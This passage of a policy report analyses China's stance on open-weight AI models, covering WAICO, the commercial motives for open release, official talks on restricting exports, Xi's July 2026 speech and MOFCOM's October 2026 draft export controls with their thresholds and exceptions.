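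No major Western democracy joined. He thinks China's talk of openness is unlikely to win them over, because they prefer smaller groups of countries with shared values. China is less concerned with them for now. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly within the Global South.

WAICO's first offers are modest. Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If all the places went to the 29 founders, each would get about 34 a year. He expects China to pay for much of the infrastructure and technical help that comes later.

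*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade earlier to finance development. A bank has to approve each loan and release the money, whereas WAICO's main benefit is access to models, which China has already delivered because anyone can download them.

This makes limits politically difficult for China. On the eve of the conference, Lin Jian said that China opposed "technological blockade" and would ensure that developing countries had "greater access to the dividend of the intelligence age" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular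 Press Conference on June 5, 2026*). An agreement in which Beijing and Washington decided which models everyone else could have would look much like ownership by major countries, and it would embarrass China in front of the governments that had just joined its new organisation.

Still, Beijing has left itself room to withhold its best models. He notes that neither Xi's speech nor the conference chair's statement nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed China to open-source models. All three promised openness, inclusion and wider access, which China could provide through training, data centres, older models or a cheap online service. The 2023 initiative did call for open-source release, but it isn't binding and doesn't require the best models to be included. Loke, who takes the promise of openness very seriously, thinks it's "almost beside the point" whether future Chinese AI comes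 as open weights, and cares more that Chinese firms keep sharing know-how and infrastructure so that others can build with AI.

If China retreated to online services, though, it could keep its formal promises but lose much of what makes its offer different. A government in Africa that used a Chinese model over the internet would depend on Beijing much as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on Washington in June. China seems aware of the problem, since its October draft export controls would make some exports to WAICO members easier.

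### Why open release pays

Diplomacy alone wouldn't make companies give away models that cost a great deal to train. They also have an economic reason, which starts with China's shortage of computing power. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5 percent of America's compute and was therefore two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. In January Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, another leading developer, had said that the gap with American models might not have narrowed. Founders have some reason to stress a shortage when they talk to investors, so Liang's figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

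Spending estimates also show the United States ahead, but they differ widely on the size of the gap. Luong cites estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, a ratio of nearly nine to one. But Bank of America had put China's spending that year at up to $98 billion, which would cut the ratio to less than four to one. Bloomberg expected the American companies to spend more than $400 billion in 2026 and the Chinese companies' spending to stay flat.

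A company that can't run as many experiments as its rivals can publish its model's weights and let outside developers do some of them. Those developers can adapt the model to new languages and tasks, find faults and work out cheaper ways to run it, and the company can use what they learn. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Luong. No other model family there had as many.

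That number is a better measure of popularity than of how much outside developers help Alibaba. Anyone can make a derivative by adjusting a model slightly for one task, and Alibaba may learn nothing from it. Volunteers also cannot supply the thousands of chips a company needs to train its next large model. Open release probably helps more by spreading good methods among laboratories. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising two techniques in open models that are now standard everywhere: splitting a model into specialised parts so that only some of them run at a time, and having the model reason through intermediate steps before it answers.

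Chinese chipmakers also benefit from public weights. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so a developer who moves to a Huawei chip has to rework a lot of code. When a popular model's weights are public, every Chinese chipmaker can tune its hardware and software to that model without asking permission. At the Shanghai conference, Paul Triolo, another of the four experts, saw chip clusters from Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and others labelled as ready for the leading Chinese models. Liang told investors that Chinese products were rapidly eroding Nvidia's advantage, but that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

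Having the weights also protects users in China. A Chinese bank or army unit with its own copy can run the model offline, train it on secret data and keep using it if the supplier withdraws. Cheung and Wang quote the legal scholar Gu Lingyun, who calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

China could get these two advantages without publishing models abroad. Alibaba could give Huawei a closed model under contract, and the government could have trusted suppliers install one inside a ministry. Publication is simpler and serves small firms that could never negotiate such a contract. But if Beijing decided a model was too dangerous to release worldwide, it could still keep much of the benefit to its chipmakers and its security.

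Foreign customers are harder to replace. Chinese consumers pay little for text-based AI, and Graylin reports that demand from abroad has become the labs' source of growth. Releasing models openly helps the labs win foreign customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by releasing an open model. Zhipu could gain attention first and sell its online service afterwards. Li also thought a closed Chinese model would have no chance in America, because "people just don't accept your API". With open weights, a suspicious customer can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there.

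Companies can give away a model's weights and still sell access to it, because large models are difficult to run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly believes that a competitor who downloads its model still needs engineers and hardware to serve it, and will struggle to match DeepSeek's costs. Chinese services are also cheap. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on an independent index, but Kimi cost about $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments developers use to price text) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

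Use of Chinese open models has grown quickly. Their downloads passed those of American open models for the first time in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite research by RAND and others. By August 2026 the Qwen models had nearly one billion cumulative downloads, a figure Chatham House takes from the South China Morning Post. One user may download the same model many times, so this isn't a count of users. Important adopters include Singapore's national AI programme, which built a recent model on Qwen.

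Distributing its models widely could give China influence over standards. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which receive high-performance models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it will last longer than exporting the rules alone. This prediction is weaker for open models than for other technologies, since users can alter the weights or switch to a rival's model. Even so, the possibility of such influence gives Chinese officials a reason to value wide distribution.

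America also struggles to stop published models from spreading. The January 2025 framework for controlling model weights exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang's conclusion that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights is too sweeping after the letter to Anthropic, but it is closer to the truth for weights that anyone can already download.

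In July 2026 senior American officials called for investigations of Chinese companies over "distillation", the training of one model on another's answers. China's Ministry of Commerce called the threat of sanctions "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), and said that many American companies distilled Chinese models too. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Foreign businesses that rely on these models have become allies for Beijing, and it would lose them if it cut off the supply itself.

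A rule against publishing dangerous models would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, even if it named no country. Most leading American companies already keep their weights private and would lose little. Their Chinese competitors would have to give up their main way of attracting foreign developers, and would still lack the chips to serve those developers online. A Chinese negotiator could sincerely share the fear of bioterrorism and still ask for something in return, such as more chips. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai already link chips to safety, arguing that the chip controls make AI less safe because laboratories short of compute cut back on testing.

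The economic case for releasing models openly may not last, however. It depends on Chinese companies being behind, and some of them already keep models closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not release its Doubao models. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen3-Max only as a service. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's managers wanted more revenue from such services, while its engineers wanted to release the weights in full. The incentives will probably change further if China catches up, because a leader has more to lose from giving away its weights and methods. Beijing might then restrict its best models for the same commercial and strategic reasons that lead American companies to keep theirs closed, even if it were no more worried about terrorists than before.

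## The case that China wants its own controls and has not settled how far to go

Beijing has already begun to keep some Chinese AI at home. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, reported for Reuters that officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law. China took these steps alone, without asking any other country to do the same.

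Some observers see the start of a settled policy, in which Beijing now regards its best AI as a national asset and will control it whatever others do. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, thinks China and the United States both increasingly treat their leading models as national assets. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Chinese officials know Washington works with American developers to control who gets dangerous tools such as Mythos, and want to be able to do the same.

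Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford University, thinks much less is settled. He argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government embraces open models, cares just as much about security, and hasn't decided how to balance the two. Both views could be right, since a government can be sure it wants the power to restrict its models but unsure when to use it. But they lead to different forecasts. If Beijing is simply guarding an asset, restrictions should follow once Chinese models are good enough to be worth guarding. If Webster is right, whether restrictions follow depends a lot on what happens next.

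### The meetings of June and July 2026

The best evidence that Beijing is considering limits on models themselves is Potkin's report, published on 7 July. Three unnamed people told Potkin that over the previous month MOFCOM had led meetings with major technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). NDRC officials also attended. The participants discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of the three people said the limits could cover both closed and more open models.

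One unnamed source said officials had also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Both claims come from that one person, so they are less certain than the meetings themselves.

Two sources said that officials were still discussing the scope of the restrictions, which might apply only to future models. It wasn't clear when or whether the restrictions would take effect, and Potkin couldn't learn how they would work. Neither the two government bodies nor the three companies answered Reuters' questions.

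Two weeks later the Financial Times published a similar account, citing two people involved in the discussions. According to Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026), MOFCOM and other regulators had been asking AI and chip companies how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and "star start-ups". Pakistan Today's *China weighs tighter export curbs on AI and chips* (2026), citing the same FT report, adds that the review covered foreign access to advanced models, data and chip designs. Yang's *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (2026) notes that the measures could appear in the next revision of the export catalogue, China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The two newspapers' sources may overlap, but it seems fairly safe to say that MOFCOM was consulting companies about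 export limits.

Later accounts made the talks sound more advanced than they were. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says they covered options "as far as barring public release". Potkin attributes that option to a separate discussion among legal experts in May, and mentions that discussion only as a hint of what the ministry might do.

Fear of American AI was part of the background. Two of Potkin's sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. But keeping Chinese models at home wouldn't stop Washington from using Mythos to attack Chinese computers. The obvious responses are better defences and, as the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi has urged, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. The fear therefore better explains why officials now take powerful models seriously than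 why they would restrict exports.

Meanwhile, the companies kept publishing their models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, nine days after Potkin's report, and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Cheung and Wang quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who was surprised that Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. Webster infers that officials didn't consider the risk unacceptable, since the government could have stopped the release. That inference assumes somebody in government had assessed the model, but no agency is clearly responsible for judging frontier models, so nobody may have made a decision at all. In either case, the release suggests that Beijing had not already decided to keep its best models within China.

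### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot's announcement. The government published the full speech in Chinese and English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, that outsiders had previously seen only summaries of Xi's most detailed remarks on AI, because he made them to the Politburo, the party's top leadership body.

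Xi began by asking, among other questions, how humans should get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He then offered four observations. In the first, on openness, he called AI a new engine of growth and urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

In his second observation, on risk, Xi said AI should be "secure and controllable". He said countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, prevent malicious use, and keep AI under human control at all times. In the same paragraph, he asked them to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above another's.

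The rest of the speech was mostly about fairness between countries. Xi said that AI shouldn't erode the world's cultural diversity and that the United Nations should play an important role in governing it. He said developing countries needed help so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice", and he announced the training places and cooperation centres for them. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Near the end he returned to the dangers, saying that governments had to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI was advancing so quickly.

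Some newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, read the line on open source as an endorsement of open models. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, disagrees. The Chinese phrase, *kaiyuan kaifang* ("open source and openness"), goes back to the government's 2017 AI plan, which predates today's language models and used the phrase to mean sharing research and technology in general. In March 2026 Xinhua still used it for the design of AI chips. Webster gives the same history but accepts that the phrase now refers to open weights too. ASPI's Alex Colville thinks the phrase is vague enough for Beijing to withdraw frontier models later without contradicting Xi.

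Two days after the speech, Alibaba announced that it would publish Qwen-3.8, having kept the previous version closed. It may have been obeying the government, but it also had a commercial motive. Webster notes that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue when other companies run its models. Chinese companies also disagree internally about openness. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that when Colville visited China in May, Moonshot technicians said the company's researchers favoured open models while its marketing team wanted the stronger revenue from closed ones. A company's choice to open or close a model is therefore weak evidence of what the government wants.

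The line on loss of control was newer. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", but Arcesati points out that this can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) more probably means AI systems that misbehave, and Arcesati knows of no earlier case of Xi using the phrase specifically about AI. Another contributor to DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that Xi gave the risks a prominent place. Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of a speech or mention it briefly in a list. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, but leaves open whether action will follow.

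Even if Xi is sincerely worried about losing control of AI, it doesn't follow that he wants to limit its spread. A model could escape control in the data centre of the company that built it, and an export ban wouldn't help with that. Fewer copies would mean fewer places where something could go wrong, but Xi didn't make that argument. He asked for better monitoring and emergency plans, which a country can adopt while its companies keep publishing their models.

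Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security could also cause trouble for MOFCOM. He was presumably criticizing Washington, but if Beijing restricts its own models on national security grounds, other governments can quote his words back at it.

### Equal weight for development and security

In Chinese, Xi repeated an old formula, that China gives development and security equal weight (*fazhan he anquan bingzhong*). The official English translation says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which might lead a reader to think security had moved ahead of development.

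Webster traces the idea to 2014, when Xi declared that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". A key Chinese regulation on generative AI also directs the state to put equal emphasis on both. The formula includes no rule for cases where the two conflict.

Xi's formula, that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development, can support either side of a dispute over whether to let a company publish a powerful model. An official who favors release can say that it helps Chinese AI develop and so makes China safer. Cheung and Wang found Chinese scholars making a similar argument when they described open weights as a protection against foreign suppliers. An official who opposes release can reply that a disaster or a lost secret would set the whole industry back. The formula does not specify when a risk becomes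 too great or who decides.

The Mandarin word *anquan* adds to the uncertainty because it means both "safety" and "security". An official who says that a model raises *anquan* concerns may be thinking of protecting people from a faulty model, a power grid from hackers or a company's secrets from foreign buyers.

Webster concludes that Chinese leaders know the two aims can conflict and insist on having both. He expects them to curb open releases only when they face security risks that they can't reduce in other ways and that outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. The possible triggers he considers range from cyberattacks to engineered pathogens. The claim that Beijing is undecided is hard to disprove on its own, since an undecided government might allow one release and block another. The prediction that officials will try milder measures before a ban is more useful because events could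 prove it wrong.

Webster also questions why foreigners keep expecting a clampdown. Observers have predicted one since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Chinese companies have continued to publish. He compares these observers to American political scientists who kept asking why China hadn't become a democracy as it grew richer. The comparison is a fair warning against treating each rumour from MOFCOM as the end of open Chinese AI. It is less persuasive against the evidence of July 2026, when officials were discussing restrictions with the companies that would have to obey them.

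### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese legal scholars have suggested ways to keep most models open and restrict the rest. The best-known plan comes from Chen Bing of Nankai University, who presented it in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen would sort open-source technology into three tiers. For basic, general-purpose technology, developers would only have to file information with a regulator. "Strategic and frontier" technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Developers would in principle not open core technology that affects national security, or would open it only to a limited extent under strict control.

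Huang Li proposes a negative list of models that developers may not release openly. It would include any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's test is what a model can do, much like Xiao Qian's in the Tsinghua collection, while Chen's depends more on how important the technology is to the country. Huang's rule on vulnerabilities may be too broad. Finding bugs is part of ordinary programming, so a strict regulator could use the rule to stop the open release of almost any good coding model.

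These scholars don't necessarily oppose open models. Zhang Huibin, who expects open weights to spread Chinese standards abroad, also supports tiered regulation. In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), Zhang and Xu Lei recommend turning open weights into widely available infrastructure while China keeps control of the technology. For them, restricting a few models is compatible with spreading the others.

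None of this is law. Cheung and Wang first say that Beijing is "converging" on tiered governance, but later describe a conversation among legal scholars and in party media, which fits their evidence better. The roundtable shows that a court was interested in the subject, but courts don't write export controls. A major state research fund supports Huang's work, which probably means that the government wants the topic studied, but doesn't mean that it accepts Huang's answer.

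Scholars have also written whole draft laws. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another supporter of tiers, led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence. Its full title calls it an expert draft for suggestions, and neither the legislature nor the cabinet commissioned it. By 2026 a group at Nanjing University had produced a third model AI law, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Because several drafts are competing, a foreign reader can find Chinese scholars who support quite different policies.

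One sign of interest beyond the universities came in late July, when Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's commentary account, began explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. State media may do this to prepare the public for a policy or to see how people react before anyone has chosen one.

### National advantage or non-proliferation

A country may keep an AI model from foreigners to protect its own advantage or to stop dangerous AI from spreading. One clue to its motive is who can still use the model. According to Potkin's summary of the May roundtable, the most sensitive models might be "restricted to domestic use". That would cut off a hospital in Nairobi but might leave a fraudster in Shenzhen with access, so the restriction would suit a government concerned with national advantage. This isn't conclusive, because China can watch its own users more closely. People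 there go through several layers of identity checks to get online, as Webster mentions, so officials may sincerely believe that a dangerous model is safer at home.

The purpose of a restriction also affects when it would end. A Chinese company might build a model that is unusually good at designing pathogens, and a year later an American company might build a better one and keep it closed. The Chinese model would then no longer give China much of an advantage, so a government that cared only about advantage could let its developer publish it. A government worried about terrorists would continue to withhold it, because they still wouldn't have anything like it. Huang's list would keep the model closed for as long as it could help make a weapon, while Chen's scheme might make it easier to release simply because it was no longer at the frontier.

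Non-proliferation also requires help from other countries, since a single foreign release can undo one government's restraint. A government seeking an advantage would welcome its rivals giving their models away. Neither Reuters nor the Financial Times reported that MOFCOM wanted other countries to adopt similar limits. China did make a broader request at the Shanghai conference, where, according to ASPI, the official summary of the high-level meeting recommended keeping "terrorist, extremist and transnational organized crime groups" from using AI. But that recommendation and Xi's speech were both about preventing misuse, and neither called for governments to withhold models.

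Judged this way, the meetings of June and July look mostly like an effort to protect national advantage. Officials talked about overseas access, theft and investors, and the Financial Times' sources said the aim was to keep Chinese technology from the West. Arcesati finds it unclear whether the possible restrictions reflect concern about AI safety or about know-how leaking, but the reported details fit the second explanation better. Those details come from at most five anonymous people, however, and officials may have had reasons they didn't share with the companies.

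A restriction that China adopts for selfish reasons could still keep a dangerous model from terrorists abroad. But that protection would be unreliable, because Beijing could lift the restriction as soon as selling or publishing the model became more useful. MOFCOM had to state its reasons more openly in October, when it published draft controls that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described as "not the end of open weight".

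## What the draft export controls of October 2026 would restrict

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 商务部) and science ministry published the draft on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require companies to get a licence to export the other 26.

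The draft is better evidence of Beijing's intentions than a speech, because officials had to write down what they would withhold. It is an odd non-proliferation measure, because a Chinese company could give a very powerful model to the whole world more easily than it could install the same model for one foreign bank.

### A draft with one rule already in force

The public had until 15 November to comment. No final version seems to have appeared since, and an earlier revision suggests that it could take many months. The ministries opened consultation on that revision on 30 December 2022 and published the finished catalogue almost a year later, on 21 December 2023. Over that period, the number of new items fell from seven to four. *因时而变*, a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (2024), adds that the ministries narrowed or clarified some of the 2022 draft's new entries on frontier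 technology after hearing from industry.

The AI thresholds could also change before they become law. Two texts of the catalogue's 2025 revision, one from the city of Changzhou and the other from a Chinese business site, set different thresholds for the same battery materials. One uses the density of the packed powder at a pressure of 300 megapascals and the other at 220.

One duty took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty also covers exports already under way by that date. Companies have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list. A company must register if it sells ownership of a technology to someone abroad or licenses a Chinese technology for use abroad. It must also register if the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, which could cover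 a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the technology's destination and purpose, and its approximate expected earnings. MOFCOM's summary of the form doesn't mention any test for dangerous abilities. Registration isn't a licence. As the announcement is worded, a company could register today and then export a technology that the ministries want to ban, unless another law prevented it.

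### What is on the AI list

The details are in an annex to the announcement. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer from a little-known AI site, lists several of the annex's items with their official codes, which end in J if export is banned and X if it needs a licence. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post about the draft by the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian. MOFCOM's spokesperson named a few more items when answering reporters' questions on the day of the announcement. Together, these sources describe most of what matters for this report, but not all 23 items.

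| Technology | Proposed treatment | Test, where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Ban | | MOFCOM's spokesperson |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | Trained on such data, then offered as a service | Token Runner |
| Agents for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | Built mainly for those uses | ChinaTechNews.com |
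| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | | MOFCOM's spokesperson |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Licence | Any size | ChinaTechNews.com |
| The most powerful large models | Licence | 10^26 training operations, or 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten rank | Token Runner |
| Advanced agents | Licence | 20-step tasks, 60 agents at once, 200 tools | Token Runner |
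| AI chip design and advanced packaging | Licence | 14 nanometres or below for chip design | Token Runner |
| Technology for computing clusters | Licence | More than 10,000 accelerator cards | Token Runner |

The ban on malicious code comes closest to non-proliferation as Western governments understand it. "Mutation" here means that the software keeps rewriting an attack program so that defences that look for known patterns no longer detect it. MOFCOM's spokesperson said such tools could attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems.

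It isn't clear how far this ban would reach. Any model that is good at programming can probably write malicious code once somebody has removed its refusals. If that ability is enough, the ban would cover nearly every strong Chinese model. The spokesperson once described the technology as something AI drives "autonomously", which suggests that the ban would cover only purpose-built tools. But that word isn't in the item's name, and Xinhua left it out of its account of the ministry's explanation. The narrower reading is more likely, because the spokesperson also promised that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies.

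Chinese companies would need only a licence to export tools that find security vulnerabilities. This is sensible because people defending a bank's computers look for the same flaws as people attacking them, and a total ban would block sales to both.

The rules on data address a different risk. A model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data, so a foreigner who held the weights might be able to extract Chinese secrets from them. China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as information that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. "Important data" is the next level down. The risk doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so a small model that couldn't help anyone build a weapon would still need a licence if its developer had trained it on important data.

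The ban on certain agents is probably also meant to protect secrets. An agent that a company built to run part of China's power grid would contain a lot of knowledge about the grid. Keeping it in China would protect the country, but it wouldn't make grids elsewhere any safer from terrorists.

Whether a system of advanced agents needs a licence depends on its size. The draft refers to systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. Token Runner's summary doesn't make clear whether a system must meet all three conditions. If it must, a single agent would not need this licence even if it could rob a bank, but a system of 60 agents might need one just to plan freight deliveries.

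#### The three tests for large models

A model that meets any one of the tests requires a licence. The compute threshold, 10^26 operations, is the same as the one the American framework of January 2025 set for closed models. Few Chinese models are likely to have reached it. Luong estimated that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run of 2025 in that comparison, used about 15 percent of that amount.

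The parameter test is easier to meet. Splitting a model into specialised parts, as DeepSeek does, lets it have far more parameters without much more compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every parameter in use and every token of training text. Suppose that a model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but uses 50 billion for each token, and that it trains on 30 trillion tokens. (These last two figures are only for illustration.) Its training takes

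6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

or 9 percent of the compute threshold. It would still need a licence because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. If the ministries had copied only the American number, they would have missed it.

A model meets the ranking test if it is in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. This test catches small models that are unusually good. A model's legal status can also change when competitors release better models. If Google and OpenAI each publish a few, a Chinese model may drop to twelfth place. Its developer may then be free to export it if it is below the other two thresholds, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before.

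A company may also find it hard to tell how its models rank, since different public evaluations rank different models first. Token Runner couldn't confirm which companies' models the rules would cover, and MOFCOM named none.

#### Designs and finished chips

The last two licences in the table are for know-how about hardware. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls don't apply to products made with the listed technologies. A Chinese chipmaker would therefore need a licence to transfer an advanced design abroad, but the catalogue wouldn't restrict its sales of the finished chips.

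American controls and Belfield's treaty both focus mainly on finished chips. Beijing would have good reason to control chip sales as well if it wanted to limit who can train dangerous models. The draft is roughly what we would expect if Beijing wanted to stop foreign companies from learning how to make Chinese chips. But China has few advanced chips to spare at the moment, so it may not have thought their sale worth regulating.

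### What the exceptions let through

The announcement excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain "through open source, academic papers and other means". This is reasonable, because nobody could withdraw technology that is already public. The rules therefore can't restrict the models that Chinese companies have published so far, including Kimi K3.

MOFCOM does treat new releases of listed technology as exports, but the spokesperson said that open-source release would qualify for "automatic licences and other facilitation measures". The company would apply, and the ministry would approve the export almost at once, an approach called *ji bao ji chu* in Chinese, roughly "report it and it leaves". Chinese companies would get the same treatment when they use their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research with foreign resources or help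 to write international standards.

A company can't get a licence, even an automatic one, for a technology that the ministries would ban from export. The open-source exception therefore seems to cover only the restricted items, which would mean that a company could not publish a tool for generating malicious code, even as open source.

The wording leaves some doubt, however, which one sentence in the final version could settle. In the answer on biomedicine, the spokesperson limited the automatic licences for emergencies and joint research to "restricted" technologies. The answer on AI refers to open-sourcing AI technologies without that limit. The exclusion for technology in the public domain isn't limited to restricted items either. If somebody had published a malicious-code tool before the rules took effect, a Chinese company could argue that it was free to export the same tool. If a developer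 broke the rules by publishing one afterwards, the ministries would have to decide whether an illegal release puts a technology in the public domain.

Even on the stricter reading, the exception is very wide. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery is a restricted item, so a company selling such a tool to one foreign security firm would have to go through an ordinary licence review. But nothing in the spokesperson's answer rules out an automatic licence for a company that publishes the same tool for everyone.

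The draft rules don't cover online services. MOFCOM says the central question is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country, and an online service sends only its answers abroad. The ministry says "lightweight" installation on a user's own device isn't covered either, which is harder to explain, because the device has to hold some version of the weights. Presumably officials were thinking of small models on phones and laptops, but the spokesperson didn't say how small a model has to be.

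This exclusion also applies only to "restricted" models. In Token Runner's translation, the banned item on core data refers to models that companies train on such data and then offer as a service. So a company may well be unable to offer foreigners a model trained on core data, even online.

Members of WAICO would get even better terms. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for exports that members need for capacity-building, sharing technology and making rules together. MOFCOM hasn't explained what this would involve or asked members to do anything about security in return. In Belfield's treaty, a country gets access to chips by accepting inspections, whereas under the draft controls it would get easier access to Chinese AI by joining an organisation whose founders include Russia, Cuba and Venezuela. The promise helps China keep its word to developing countries, but it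 doesn't help keep technology away from terrorists, who could steal it from a member as easily as from anyone else.

### One large model and four routes abroad

If the ministries adopted the draft unchanged, a Chinese company's successor to Kimi K3 with the same 2.8 trillion parameters would be a restricted technology, even if the company had used no core or important data. The draft would restrict the model because it has more than 2 trillion parameters, whatever its other qualities.

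*Open release.* The company applies for an automatic licence, receives it with little or no delay and uploads the weights, which anyone in any country can then copy. The model is now in the public domain, and the catalogue no longer applies to it.

*Online access.* The company keeps the weights on its servers in China and sells access through an API. It needs no licence, and it keeps control over who uses the model.

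A bank in Brazil might want to run a copy of a Chinese company's model on its own servers, so that its clients' data never leaves the building. MOFCOM counts providing that copy as exporting the technology, so the company needs an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. Brazil is a founding member of WAICO, so the company might get easier terms if it could present the sale as capacity-building.

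*The developer's own cloud abroad.* The company puts the model in a data centre it owns in Malaysia to give customers there faster service. This is an export too, but MOFCOM considers the risk "relatively controllable" and may grant an automatic licence. Many start-ups rent their servers abroad, and the ministry's answer doesn't make clear whether a rented data centre would count as the developer's own.

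This order of strictness is strange if the aim is to keep dangerous models from dangerous people. The bank faces the strictest review even though it is a known, regulated customer with good reason to guard the weights, while an open release, which makes the weights available to everyone, faces almost no review. Once the company has published the weights, the bank can simply download them. The ordinary licence would therefore matter only for models that their developers want to keep closed.

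The draft makes much more sense as a way to protect trade secrets. A company that publishes its weights has already given the secret away, so little is left for the government to guard. If the company keeps them private, the secret could leak from a copy on a foreign server. The developer's own data centre is safer than a customer's, and an API is safer than both. The draft's treatment of the three private routes follows exactly this order.

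But the open-release rule is also puzzling if Beijing regards its best models as national assets. A government that wanted to keep such an asset wouldn't let a private company give it to the Americans. The draft would allow this because it protects secrets only for as long as their owners want to keep them.

### The first two registrations

Two companies reportedly used the new procedure within a week. On Thursday 22 October, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to ChinaTechNews.com. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models under Announcement No. 48, Token Runner reports. Yuyuan Tantian's post is the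 only source for DeepSeek's registration.

The announcement requires only that a company register, and it sets no standard that a model could pass or fail. The two companies finished registering within six days of the rule's publication. News headlines said that Beijing had "cleared" or "approved" their models, which suggests that officials examined them. Officials may have done so earlier, perhaps during the internet regulator's tests, but neither MiniMax's statement nor the post, as reported, mentions a safety assessment.

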